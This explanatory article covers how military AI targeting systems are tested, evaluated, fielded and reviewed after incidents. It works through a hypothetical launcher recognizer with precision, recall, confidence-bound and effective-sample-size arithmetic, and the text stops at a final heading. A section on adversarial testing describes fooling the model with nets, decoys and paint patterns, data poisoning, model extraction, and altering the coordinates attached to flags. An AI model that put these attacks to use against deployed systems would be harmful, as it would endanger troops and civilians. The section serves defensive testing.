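# Testing and post-incident review of military AI systems

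## What do testing and post-incident review control?

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone video, to rank possible targets for a commander and, in a few weapons, to pick a target and attack it without anyone approving that particular strike. They try to control these systems partly through testing and post-incident review. Testing produces evidence about how a system behaves, and a post-incident review examines why something went wrong and what must change. Both can control people's decisions about whether troops get a system, what they may use it for, and whether they keep using it after it has failed or hurt someone. They don't steer a weapon while it is being used; operators, commanders and built-in safeguards do that.

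Here, an AI-enabled system is a military system in which a component that learned from data, or a general-purpose AI model like those behind chatbots, affects what the system does or recommends. The most detailed public rules for these systems are American.

### Weapons, decision aids and agents

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The full wording, printed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. Russia's V2U drone is a recent example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons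 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack a target even where jamming has cut its radio link.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous. A weapon's classification depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. With different settings and standing orders, much the same drone would be an autonomous weapon.

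A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review the labels. The software can then propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike, and a user gives the order.

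An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). Newer agents get a goal without a list of steps and choose which databases to query and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

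These categories overlap. "Agent" describes how the software works, while the other two labels describe who picks the target, so Agent Network is an agent system doing decision support. The label matters because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. On its face, this means a targeting tool can shape hundreds of strikes without the special senior approval that a single new type of autonomous munition needs. On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns, including about a revision that would compress testing.

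### Evidence and the decision to field

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps that people often treat as one when they speak of a system "passing its tests." Testing generates data about a system's behavior under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. The determination to field is the decision to put the system into service, based on that judgment and on operational need, cost and schedule.

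In the United States, developers and government test teams look for faults during development. Operational test agencies then try the system with typical users under realistic conditions. These test organizations also analyze the results and write the evaluations, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses operational tests. Someone outside the test organization typically decides whether to field the system. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, three officials must agree before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need".

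The separation matters because test results alone cannot determine whether to field a system. That decision also depends on how much risk somebody has agreed to accept. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of enemy launchers. A commander under rocket fire, whose tired analysts find half of them, might want it immediately, but the same figure might be far too low for a weapon that fires without human approval.

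Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, several of them from the Pentagon's own AI office, build this into their definition of assurance. It is sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks", and only "while operating within its defined scope". Someone has to decide which risks are unacceptable. And the confidence stops at the edge of the scope. A related term is the operating envelope: the conditions and uses for which there is evidence that the system performs acceptably. Officials normally try to keep permission inside the envelope, but nothing forces the two to match. An official can approve a use that nobody has tested. (An assurance case is the document that sets out the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.)

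### Why learned systems are harder to test

Programmers have long written AI systems that follow explicit rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats these as "just software", which testers can handle with standard methods. Machine learning poses a new problem for testers. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the training process arrives at a procedure. That procedure is stored in numerical parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some vision models, and few have a meaning that a tester could identify by reading them.

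The first difficulty is that testers have no complete specification to test against. A programmer can state the correct fuel gauge reading for every level in the tank, but nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a rocket launcher, which is why developers train a model on examples. Conventional software also has some unspecified behavior, but here most of the behavior is unspecified. Testers therefore work with a statistical target, such as a share of launchers found under certain conditions.

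Both AI models and the tests used to evaluate them depend on data. A model trained on poor or unbalanced examples will behave badly in ways that reflect them, and testers often cannot collect enough examples of their own. If developers and testers both use footage from one summer exercise, the test will omit the same conditions as the training data, and the model's score will look excellent despite the gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI, therefore calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see. This helps prevent a model from scoring well on memorized examples, but it helps reveal gaps in the training data only if the testers got their data from a different source.

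Unfamiliar conditions cause the most trouble in the field. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It gives the example of a model that mislabels an object absent from its training data, and the label is then used in a targeting decision. Testers of older equipment can often interpolate between test results: if a truck's brakes hold at 30 and at 50 miles an hour, they will very probably hold at 40. Interpolation is less reliable for learned models, since a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also cautions that a model with a good technical score may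 not perform well on the mission.

### One tool, from first test to new limits

In a hypothetical case, an army buys a tool that searches drone video for truck-mounted rocket launchers. The developers trained it on footage from dry country in summer. A test team films 2,000 other vehicles in similar country, 1,000 of them launchers, and does not share the footage with the developers. The tool flags 950 vehicles, of which 900 are launchers. It therefore finds 90 percent of the launchers, and about 5 percent of its flags are wrong.

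The evaluators judge this good enough for daylight and dry terrain, provided an analyst checks every flag against a second source. The tool did much worse at dusk, and nobody tested it on snow. The fielding official approves it only for daylight and dry terrain and requires the analyst's check.

Some months later the tool flags a civilian lorry carrying long steel pipes. The analyst confirms the flag, and a strike kills the driver. A review team collects the video, the model version, the screen the analyst saw and the approval with its limits. If the drone kept no usable recording, the inquiry may go little further. The National Academies point out that aircraft carrying such models must be able to record suitable sensor data and send it back. To reach the right conclusion, the team also needs facts beyond the event itself.

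Suppose the tool wrongly flagged a lorry as a launcher on a clear summer day, and the second source was checked as required. One wrong flag proves little, because some errors were expected. So the team runs the tool on a hundred lorries with long loads, and it flags sixty of them as launchers. The team then finds that the original test footage contains almost no such lorries. In this case, an unfit system was put into service. The tool could not do the job that the official approved it for, and the test could not have revealed this. The army has to restrict or withdraw the tool and repair both the test and the model. It should also find out how the evaluators accepted footage with that gap.

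Suppose instead that the incident happened in snow, after the unit had moved north. The tool may still work as well as ever in dry country. It is a sound system that was used outside its operating envelope, so the main question is how it came to be running there, rather than how to improve the model. Perhaps nobody told the unit about the limit, or the commander knew about it and took the risk. Training for the unit, clearer orders or a software lock might do more good than retraining the model.

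Real cases can be less clear. If the limit was in an approval document that no analyst saw, both descriptions partly fit. The directive's list of causes of failure, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, and this seems right. A tool that gives its users no sign of its limits has a design fault, even if its model is good.

Suppose the developers now add pipe lorries and snow scenes to the training data. This produces a different model, so the testers can no longer rely on the old scores. The model needs revalidation, which is renewed testing after a change to see whether earlier evidence still holds. The testers must cover the old conditions as well as the new ones, because a model can improve on pipe lorries and get worse at something it used to do well. They also need fresh footage, since the model has already trained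 on the scenes from the review. In this round, it flags only four pipe lorries in a hundred but still misses a third of the launchers in snow. The official approves the new version for dry terrain in daylight, keeps the ban on using it in snow, and requires an on-screen warning whenever the ground is white.

### Harm without a malfunction

"Incident" and "impact review" have no standard military definition for AI. The glossary of the Department of Defense manual on operational testing has no entry for either. Kapusta and colleagues adapt "mishap" from the Pentagon's safety standard to mean an event or series of events that results in harm. This definition excludes errors caught before they cause harm, such as when an analyst spots the pipe lorry in time.

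Here, an incident is an event in which an AI-enabled system failed, acted outside its permitted use, or caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not, such as the lorry spotted in time. A post-incident review examines why an incident happened and what must change. A post-impact review examines how an AI-supported action affected people and the mission, whether or not anything malfunctioned.

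Post-incident review is useful even when the software met its specification. The imagined tool was approved on a test in which one flag in nineteen was wrong. If field conditions matched the test exactly, a thousand flags would include about 53 mistakes, all within specification. The analyst's check is meant to catch them, but whether it does so under pressure depends on people and workload, which can't be learned by measuring the model. The tool may also be right about the launcher while the strike kills a family in the house beside it, which the tool was not built to look for. In either case, an inquiry that looked only for a software fault would find none and close.

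Review becomes more pressing as the number of strikes grows. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. In the same analysis, CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigor or judgment. That may be true, but someone has to examine the results of those decisions to find out.

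In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that the operator and the operator's superiors, not the software, are responsible for whether a use of AI is lawful. If so, a review has to examine the actions of the people who set the tool's limits, checked its output and ordered the strike. It may also have to examine several strikes together, because a month of hurried confirmations can do harm that no single incident report would show.

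## How is a military AI system tested before it is used?

A military AI system's test records help explain who set its limits and why. In the United States, these records build up over a long series of tests that starts with written requirements and ends with troops using the system in conditions close to combat. Programs overlap the stages and often return to earlier ones. The order still makes sense because a fault costs far less to fix in a data file than in a drone that hundreds of units already own.

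A hypothetical vehicle recognizer can illustrate the whole testing sequence. It is a vision model that runs onboard a drone and looks for truck-mounted rocket launchers. When it flags a vehicle, it sends a picture and a position to an operator on the ground, who accepts or rejects the flag.

### Binding rules and advice

Agencies that run operational tests must follow two documents, both issued by the Department of Defense on the same day. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers all systems, and Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI. (The instruction refers AI testers to a manual numbered 5000.97, which is not on the official list. This is probably an old number for the same text.) Not all of the procedures are mandatory. For instance, agencies "must" test the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and they "may" also test the model alone.

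Most of the practical method is in two Department of Defense guidebooks on developmental testing. One covers AI-enabled systems. The other, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. Both are advice that test teams are not required to follow, and the scope note of the second reads "this guidebook is not a directive".

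The manual also has a large gap because it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers, so it covers the recognizer but not an agent built on a chatbot-style model.

The manual was still in force as of July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, had entries as recent as July 10 and showed the manual with its original date and no changes. The instruction also seems to be in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and records no replacement for the instruction, and another instruction issued under the department's new name still refers testers to it.

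But the department can set aside its own policy. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), says the January 2026 AI strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying "We are blowing up these barriers" about a list that included test and evaluation. Much of the manual is not required by statute, so the board could presumably waive those parts.

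### Turning the mission into numbers

An aim such as "give the brigade early warning of rocket launchers" is too vague to test, so program staff and testers have to replace it with measurable requirements. For example, they might require that in daylight, over dry open ground and from a height of 500 to 1,500 meters, the recognizer finds at least 85 percent of the launchers in view, at least 70 percent of its flags are correct, and each flag reaches the operator within ten seconds. They should base these figures on the mission. Ten seconds is fast enough if launchers usually stay put for several minutes, but needlessly strict if the brigade's guns need an hour to respond.

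Teams often get the requirements wrong. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable as a standing problem in the field. A survey of current projects provides some evidence too. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported 378 AI use cases in the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) and surveyed officials on ten of the projects, including some that recognize targets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets are guidelines and some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers don't show that four projects broke rules. Still, later tests measure a system against its requirements, so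 testers may never check a property that the requirements leave out.

Daylight, dry ground and the height band also form the first draft of the operating envelope. Engineers know from physics where an aircraft's behavior will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that no such theory exists for most learned models, and that they can perform badly anywhere inside the envelope as well as at its edges. The recognizer might do well at 600 and 1,200 meters but fail at 900. The draft envelope is therefore a guess about where the system works, and the later stages have to look for conditions inside it where the system fails.

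This stage produces a test strategy. Under the manual, the strategy must name the metrics, describe how testers will build their own data, and explain how they will test people and the machine together. A working group of program staff and testers drafts it, and senior Pentagon test offices must approve it for the most closely watched programs. The manual sets no minimum scores for the metrics, so each program chooses its own. If nobody can think of a test for a requirement, the program should not yet sign a contract. Testers will also need the training data and the trained model, which the company may later refuse to hand over if the contract doesn't require it to.

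### Checking the footage

Suppose the developers trained the recognizer on 30 hours of video from one firing range that shows 12 launchers. Testers need to know this before they trust any test score. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires data cards, short documents that record where data came from, how people collected and labeled it, and what it is meant for.

The manual describes four data sets. Developers train the model on a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set of similar data. Developers and testers share a test set to confirm that they measure the same thing in the same way. Testers then use an independent test set, withheld from developers, to estimate how the model will perform in operations.

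The manual forbids the independent set from sharing any "instance" with the other sets, but a set can meet this rule without being independent in practice. A minute of ordinary video of a truck contains well over a thousand frames, nearly all from almost the same angle. If a team put the odd frames in the training set and the even frames in the test set, the two sets would have no picture in common, but the score would be almost useless for predicting how the model would perform on a truck that wasn't in its training data. Testers should separate the footage by vehicle, place and day.

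The independent set must also contain unfamiliar and faulty inputs. For the recognizer, these could include a burned-out launcher, a crane with its arm folded, and a lens covered in dust. The set may contain synthetic images, but the test plan must state which data are synthetic, because if the same software generated the training and test images, the model may have learned patterns specific to that software.

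The manual suggests two possible measures of a test set's quality: how much it differs from the training set and how closely it matches the place of use. A set can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, footage from a Norwegian winter is very different from the range video but is no help to a brigade going to a desert.

The operational test agency judges the data together with a "trusted agent", whom the program manager and the testers appoint to help build and maintain the test sets. If the agency and the agent find overlap with the training footage, they should discard the score, however good it is, and delay the model test until they have new footage.

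### The model on its own

The testers now run the recognizer on 100 vehicles from the footage they withheld. Twenty are launchers. The recognizer flags 24 vehicles.

| | Launcher | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 true positives | 6 false positives |
| Not flagged | 2 false negatives | 74 true negatives |

Of the recognizer's 24 flags, 18 are correct (true positives) and 6 are wrong (false positives). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 75 percent. Recall is the share of real launchers that the recognizer finds, here 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. The recognizer meets both requirements, although 20 launchers are too few to estimate its recall with much confidence.

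The Department of Defense's manual also lists accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. Accuracy here is 92 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a recognizer that never flagged anything would score 80 percent on the same footage.

The model gives each vehicle a confidence score, and developers can trade precision against recall by choosing how high the score must be for the model to flag a vehicle. With a lower threshold, it might flag 40 vehicles and find all 20 launchers, which raises recall to 100 percent but lowers precision to 50 percent. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a miss and a false flag would each be, and testers can't determine that by looking at the model.

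Precision also depends on the mix of vehicles. In the test footage, one vehicle in five was a launcher, but on a real road it might be one in a hundred. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass and 10 are launchers. The recognizer still finds 9 of them, but it also wrongly flags about 74 of the other 990, because it makes that mistake on 6 vehicles in 80. Only 9 of the 83 flags are correct, so precision drops from 75 percent to 11 percent even though the model is the same. A precision figure is close to meaningless without the mix of vehicles used to calculate it. Test sets tend to contain a far higher share of targets than real roads do, because the testers set out to film launchers.

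All these figures are averages, which can hide the worst cases. Since testers can't safely interpolate between the conditions they tried, the Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends adding a search for failures in which each result determines the next test. For example, the software could start with a launcher that the recognizer finds easily, try different sun positions, and keep the one that lowers the confidence score most. It could then change the camera angle and continue until the recognizer misses the launcher. The search needs a simulator that the testers have reason to trust. Mathematical proof can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error, but the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook cautions that such methods become resource-intensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

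If the government's developmental test team judges that the recognizer has failed, the recognizer should stay off the drone and go back to its developers. Developers who repeatedly retrain against the same shared test set will gradually fit the model to that set, so testers should save the independent footage for late in the process and keep adding to it. Testers should also test the exact version that will fly because, according to the manual, two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

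### On the drone, simulated and real

A model that works on a desktop computer may do worse in the air. Engineers often have to compress it to fit a small onboard processor, and the Department of Defense's manual tells testers to consider how compression affects performance. Vibration also blurs the picture. The position attached to a flag may be off by 200 meters because the drone's navigation has drifted, so a correct flag sends the operator to an empty field.

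Testers begin in simulation and add real equipment step by step. The Pentagon calls this mixture "live, virtual and constructive" testing. In a constructive simulation, the computer simulates all the people, including the enemy. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment. Live testing uses real people and real equipment. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding the others as the system matures. A simulator lets the team test the recognizer in 500 dust storms in a night, or crash the drone repeatedly without damaging a real one.

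The guidebook also recommends surrogates, which stand in for the final aircraft. Software for a future combat jet might fly first on a foam hobby plane, then on a small drone such as the TigerShark, and then on the X-62A, a modified fighter. The recognizer's team could strap its computer and camera to a cheap drone.

Simulators and surrogates can mislead. Simulated dust that looks real to a person, for example, may affect a vision model differently from real dust. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, an official cannot accredit a simulation for operational testing until experts have verified it and compared it with reality. The accreditation covers only the range of operating conditions they checked.

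This stage produces measurements of the whole chain, from camera to operator's screen, and a list of failures and their consequences. In the example, the compressed model still finds nine launchers in ten at midday but only six in ten in the last hour of light. The developmental test team judges the results. A dangerous fault in simulation should stop the live flights, and a fault in flight should stop the system from going to users. The team can continue despite the fault at dusk if it removes the last hour of daylight from the operating envelope and the final approval includes that limit.

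### Operators in a hurry

Operators are supposed to catch the recognizer's mistakes, and testers have to find out how often operators do so. Under the Department of Defense's manual, an operational evaluation must consider whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behavior. It must also examine users' workload and the quality of the instructions they receive.

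One simple measure is the operator override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that operators reject. Of the 24 flags from the model test, 18 were right and 6 were wrong. With a minute for each flag, operators reject 5 of the wrong flags and accept the other. They also reject 1 real launcher by mistake, so the override rate is 6 out of 24, or 25 percent.

Then the testers send the same flags to a comparable group at the end of a night shift, with ten seconds for each. These operators reject only 2 flags, both of them wrong. The override rate falls to 8 percent, and 4 wrong flags get through instead of 1. The operators have mostly stopped checking. This is usually called automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Their results could be mistaken for an improvement because they approved all 18 launchers that the recognizer had found, one more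 than the group with plenty of time, and disagreed with the machine less often.

The override rate means little by itself, because operators should almost never override an excellent recognizer, and a high rate may show that they distrust good advice. Testers need to know whether each flag is correct and record which ones the operators reject. They also need to include enough wrong flags, because a test with only correct ones can't show whether operators trust the recognizer too much. Another group should do the same job without the recognizer. If that group wrongly approves fewer civilian trucks, the recognizer is causing harm that its own scores don't measure.

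The operational test agency judges this evidence, preferably with specialists in how people work with machines. The manual mentions cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, so the agency can check for overload as well as count errors. A failure should rule out the way of working that was tested, but not necessarily the model. For example, the agency might accept the recognizer at one flag a minute per operator and reject it at six. It would have no evidence about the rates in between until it tested them.

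### Camouflage, hacking and jamming

So far nobody has tried to fool the recognizer, but an enemy will. Pentagon live-fire testing traditionally means shooting at equipment to see what survives. For AI, the Department of Defense's manual extends it to attacks on the model. Testers must include evasion (manipulating what the system sees so that it gets the wrong answer), data poisoning (tampering with the data used to build or test it), and interrogation and extraction (questioning the system or pulling information out of it).

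Cheap materials can fool the recognizer. The test team hides ten launchers under netting, and the recognizer finds three. The team then sets out ten plywood decoys, and the recognizer flags eight. The team should also try paint patterns that a person would hardly notice. Testers who have the trained model can calculate which patterns mislead it most. An enemy with a copy could do the same, but one without a copy would have to experiment. This is one reason to test whether an attacker could extract the model from a drone that comes down behind enemy lines.

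The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), a newer set of binding rules that took effect on February 25, covers cyber testing during development. A test of the model alone would not detect an intruder who left the model unchanged but altered the coordinates attached to the objects it flags.

Testers need to check what happens when communications are lost, even though the recognizer keeps working without a link. Suppose jamming cuts the drone off for 20 minutes, and it saves its flags and sends them all when the link returns. The operator's screen fills with flags for launchers that have since driven away, and a school bus may now be where one of them was. Testers should check that the screen shows the age of each flag and that operators notice it. The same test is far more serious for an autonomous weapon, which might keep attacking after its operator has lost contact.

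This stage produces a list of the attacks that worked, what each would cost an enemy, and whether the operators noticed. Live-fire and cyber test teams judge this evidence. If a cheap attack defeats the system, commanders should not rely on the system against an enemy who could use that attack until the developers have fixed the weakness and the testers have tried again. The results also go out of date quickly, since an enemy who has lost some launchers will buy nets to protect the rest.

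### The independent trial

Up to this point, the people running the program have had a large part in the tests, and they generally want it to succeed. The operational test agency, which answers to the military service, must run the final trial under rules that limit the developer's influence. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 requires equipment that represents what troops will get, trained operators, and realistic combat conditions. It allows the developer's employees to take part only in roles they would have in a real deployment. For example, a company engineer can't sit beside the operator and adjust the confidence bar unless the army plans to deploy the engineer in that role.

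In the example, a brigade spends a week in the field against troops who play the enemy and drive 20 launchers around. The drone's camera passes over 17 of them. The recognizer flags 15, operators accept 14, and 13 positions reach the brigade's guns before the launcher has moved. In a second week, without the recognizer, the brigade learns of 6 in time. The recognizer's recall is 15 out of 17, or 88 percent, which is close to the laboratory figure. The brigade still misses 7 of the 20 launchers, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model, which an earlier test of the recognizer could not have shown.

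The agency writes a report on whether the system is effective, suitable for the troops who must run it, and able to survive. DOT&E also reports on programs on the Pentagon's oversight list, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that DOT&E's remaining employees had more work than they could handle after the 2025 staff cuts. An acquisition official then decides whether the program proceeds.

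The trial is meant to inform the decision to begin full-rate production of a major weapon or full deployment of a software system. A bad result should stop either one, but it does not do so automatically. The Department of Defense instruction tells planners to allow time and money for fixing faults and checking the repairs before the next decision. If the schedule leaves no time for this, the official making the decision may have to choose between a flawed system and no system.

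Faster routes to the field involve lighter testing. For a limited early fielding, the agency may run a smaller operational assessment in the one region where troops will use the system. On the main acquisition routes, the system must still go through the full trial later. Rapid prototyping programs use an operational demonstration instead, but if the system is going straight into service, testers must run the demonstration as though it were the full trial. Because "went through operational testing" can refer to any of these tests, it helps to ask which one was run.

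### The assurance case

By now the recognizer has a thick file of results. An assurance case puts them into an argument that someone can check. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends assurance cases, and it treats test results and mathematical proofs as evidence that one case can combine. The recognizer's could read:

- Claim: version 3 is acceptable for alerting a trained operator to possible rocket launchers, by day and over dry open ground.
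- Evidence: it found 18 of 20 launchers in withheld footage with 6 false flags, of which unhurried operators accepted 1; in the field, the brigade learned of 13 launchers in time instead of 6.
- Argument: the brigade is better off with it, and a second source must confirm every flag before a strike, so the remaining errors are within the risk that the commander has accepted.
- Limits: the case lapses in the last hour of light, on snow, against nets or decoys, above one flag a minute, or after any change to the model.

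The official who decides whether to field the recognizer should read this argument skeptically, and so should someone who had no part in writing it. If the argument fails, the recognizer should not go into service for that use, even if every score in the file is correct.

The third line of this argument is weak because nobody tested the second source. If that source is another camera on the same drone, a plywood decoy may fool both cameras. The limits are also a problem. On the road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the recognizer raises about 83 flags for every 1,000 vehicles. If 1,000 vehicles pass in an hour, a single operator gets more than one flag a minute, and the brigade is outside the limits of the assurance case before the hour is up.

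## How much does a good test result prove?

The assurance case cites a test in which the recognizer found 18 of 20 launchers, or 90 percent, when the requirement was 85 percent. But a recognizer that finds only 72 percent of launchers in the long run would still find 18 or more out of 20 about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out only long-run rates below about 72 percent. If the recognizer kept scoring 90 percent, testers would need about 150 launchers to rule out all rates below 85 percent.

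The 72 percent is a confidence bound, the edge of the range of true rates that the test has not ruled out. Testers usually work at 95 percent confidence. If they calculated bounds this way for many tests, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be correct. This doesn't mean that this recognizer has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on how good such recognizers usually are, which nobody can learn from these 20 launchers.

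### Trials without a failure

The arithmetic is easiest when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial, and no trial affects any other. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

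A hundred clean trials show that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. One failure raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The team can't repair the fault and resume the count, because the repaired system is a different one.

One in 1,000 is a reasonable standard for a heavily used tool. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US forces had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran by April 2026. If a targeting tool caused one wrong strike in every 1,000, a campaign of that size would include about a dozen wrong strikes. Yet few programs could afford 3,000 live flights. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*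 (2024) lists small samples, short schedules and tight budgets among the persistent weaknesses of Pentagon testing.

The count also assumes that somebody notices every failure. This is reasonable for a missile that misses, but less so for software that writes plans. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in which AI tools and people drew up courses of action. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that, according to the Air Force, the AI in the first experiment brought a sevenfold gain in speed and made no more mistakes than the humans. In the second, the AI was about 400 times as fast, but an official said not all of its plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. If scorers catch only half of such errors, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no recorded failures is about 6/n instead of 3/n.

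### Three thousand images from a hundred flights

Images from one drone flight share the same sun, the same dust on the lens and often the same truck, so if the recognizer gets one of them wrong, it will probably get others wrong too. The 3,000 images of vehicles that a drone can collect in an afternoon are therefore not 3,000 independent trials, and they are not enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

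Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate. Let m be the number of images per flight and r the correlation between the results on any two images from the same flight. When r is 0, one result is no guide to the next. When r is 1, every image in a flight gives the same result. Each image shares some of its luck with the other m − 1, which multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing by the same factor gives the effective sample:

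effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 3,000 images from 100 flights, m is 30. If r is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, and dividing 3,000 by 9.7 gives an effective sample of about 309. As a rough guide, a test with no failures would show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, a limit ten times as high as the one announced.

Taking more images on the same flights would hardly help. At this correlation, 100 flights can never give an effective sample of more than 333 independent trials (100 divided by 0.3), however many images the team takes. Spreading the same 3,000 images over 1,000 flights, with three from each, would give an effective sample of 1,875. So the team should spend its test budget on more flights, and on different trucks and places, before spending it on more images per flight.

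Early experience with Maven shows why r usually falls between 0 and 1. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms examined each video frame separately, so the marker around an object flickered on and off. The results on neighboring frames evidently differed. But she described later work on drone boats, where spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. A wet lens spoils every frame until it clears, so those failures come in clumps.

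Testers have to estimate r, but they can't do so from a run with no failures because every result is the same. They can use results from an earlier version that did fail, or the model's confidence scores, but they need to justify either choice. The formula also treats flights as independent, so it overstates the evidence from similar flights, such as a hundred over one range in one dry week.

Showing a fixed model the same image a thousand times usually counts as only one trial. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that most current models are deterministic once trained, so the same input produces the same output. The randomness comes from noisy sensors, missing data and the weather.

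### When targets are rare

The recognizer's precision fell from 75 to 11 percent on a road with few launchers, and a more accurate detector would also lose precision where targets are rare. Suppose a detector has 95 percent sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95 percent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 percent of non-targets. If it examines 10,000 objects, of which 1 in 100 is a target, it finds 95 of the 100 targets. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 objects, producing 495 false alarms. Of its 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16 percent.

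For the same detector, the share at other mixes is:

| Targets among the objects examined | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Improving the sensitivity barely helps. Even if the detector found all 100 targets, only 17 percent of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate has to fall. For nine in ten alarms to be right when 1 object in 100 is a target, the detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 harmless objects. To demonstrate that rate, testers need to run it on roughly 3,000 independent harmless objects without a single false alarm, so they face the sample-size problem again.

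The usual remedy is a second check. If another source, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, checks all 590 alarms, it confirms about 90 real targets and about 25 false alarms. Of the confirmed alarms, 78 percent are then correct, but five more real targets are missed. This improvement depends on the two sources' errors being unrelated, which nobody tested for the recognizer's second source.

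According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometer it assessed long after it was deployed in Ukraine. Over an area ten kilometers by ten, that would be a thousand wrong detections. Nobody can calculate the share of alarms that were correct without knowing how many real targets were there, but the figure gives some idea of how much checking the analysts had to do.

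### From the test range to the war

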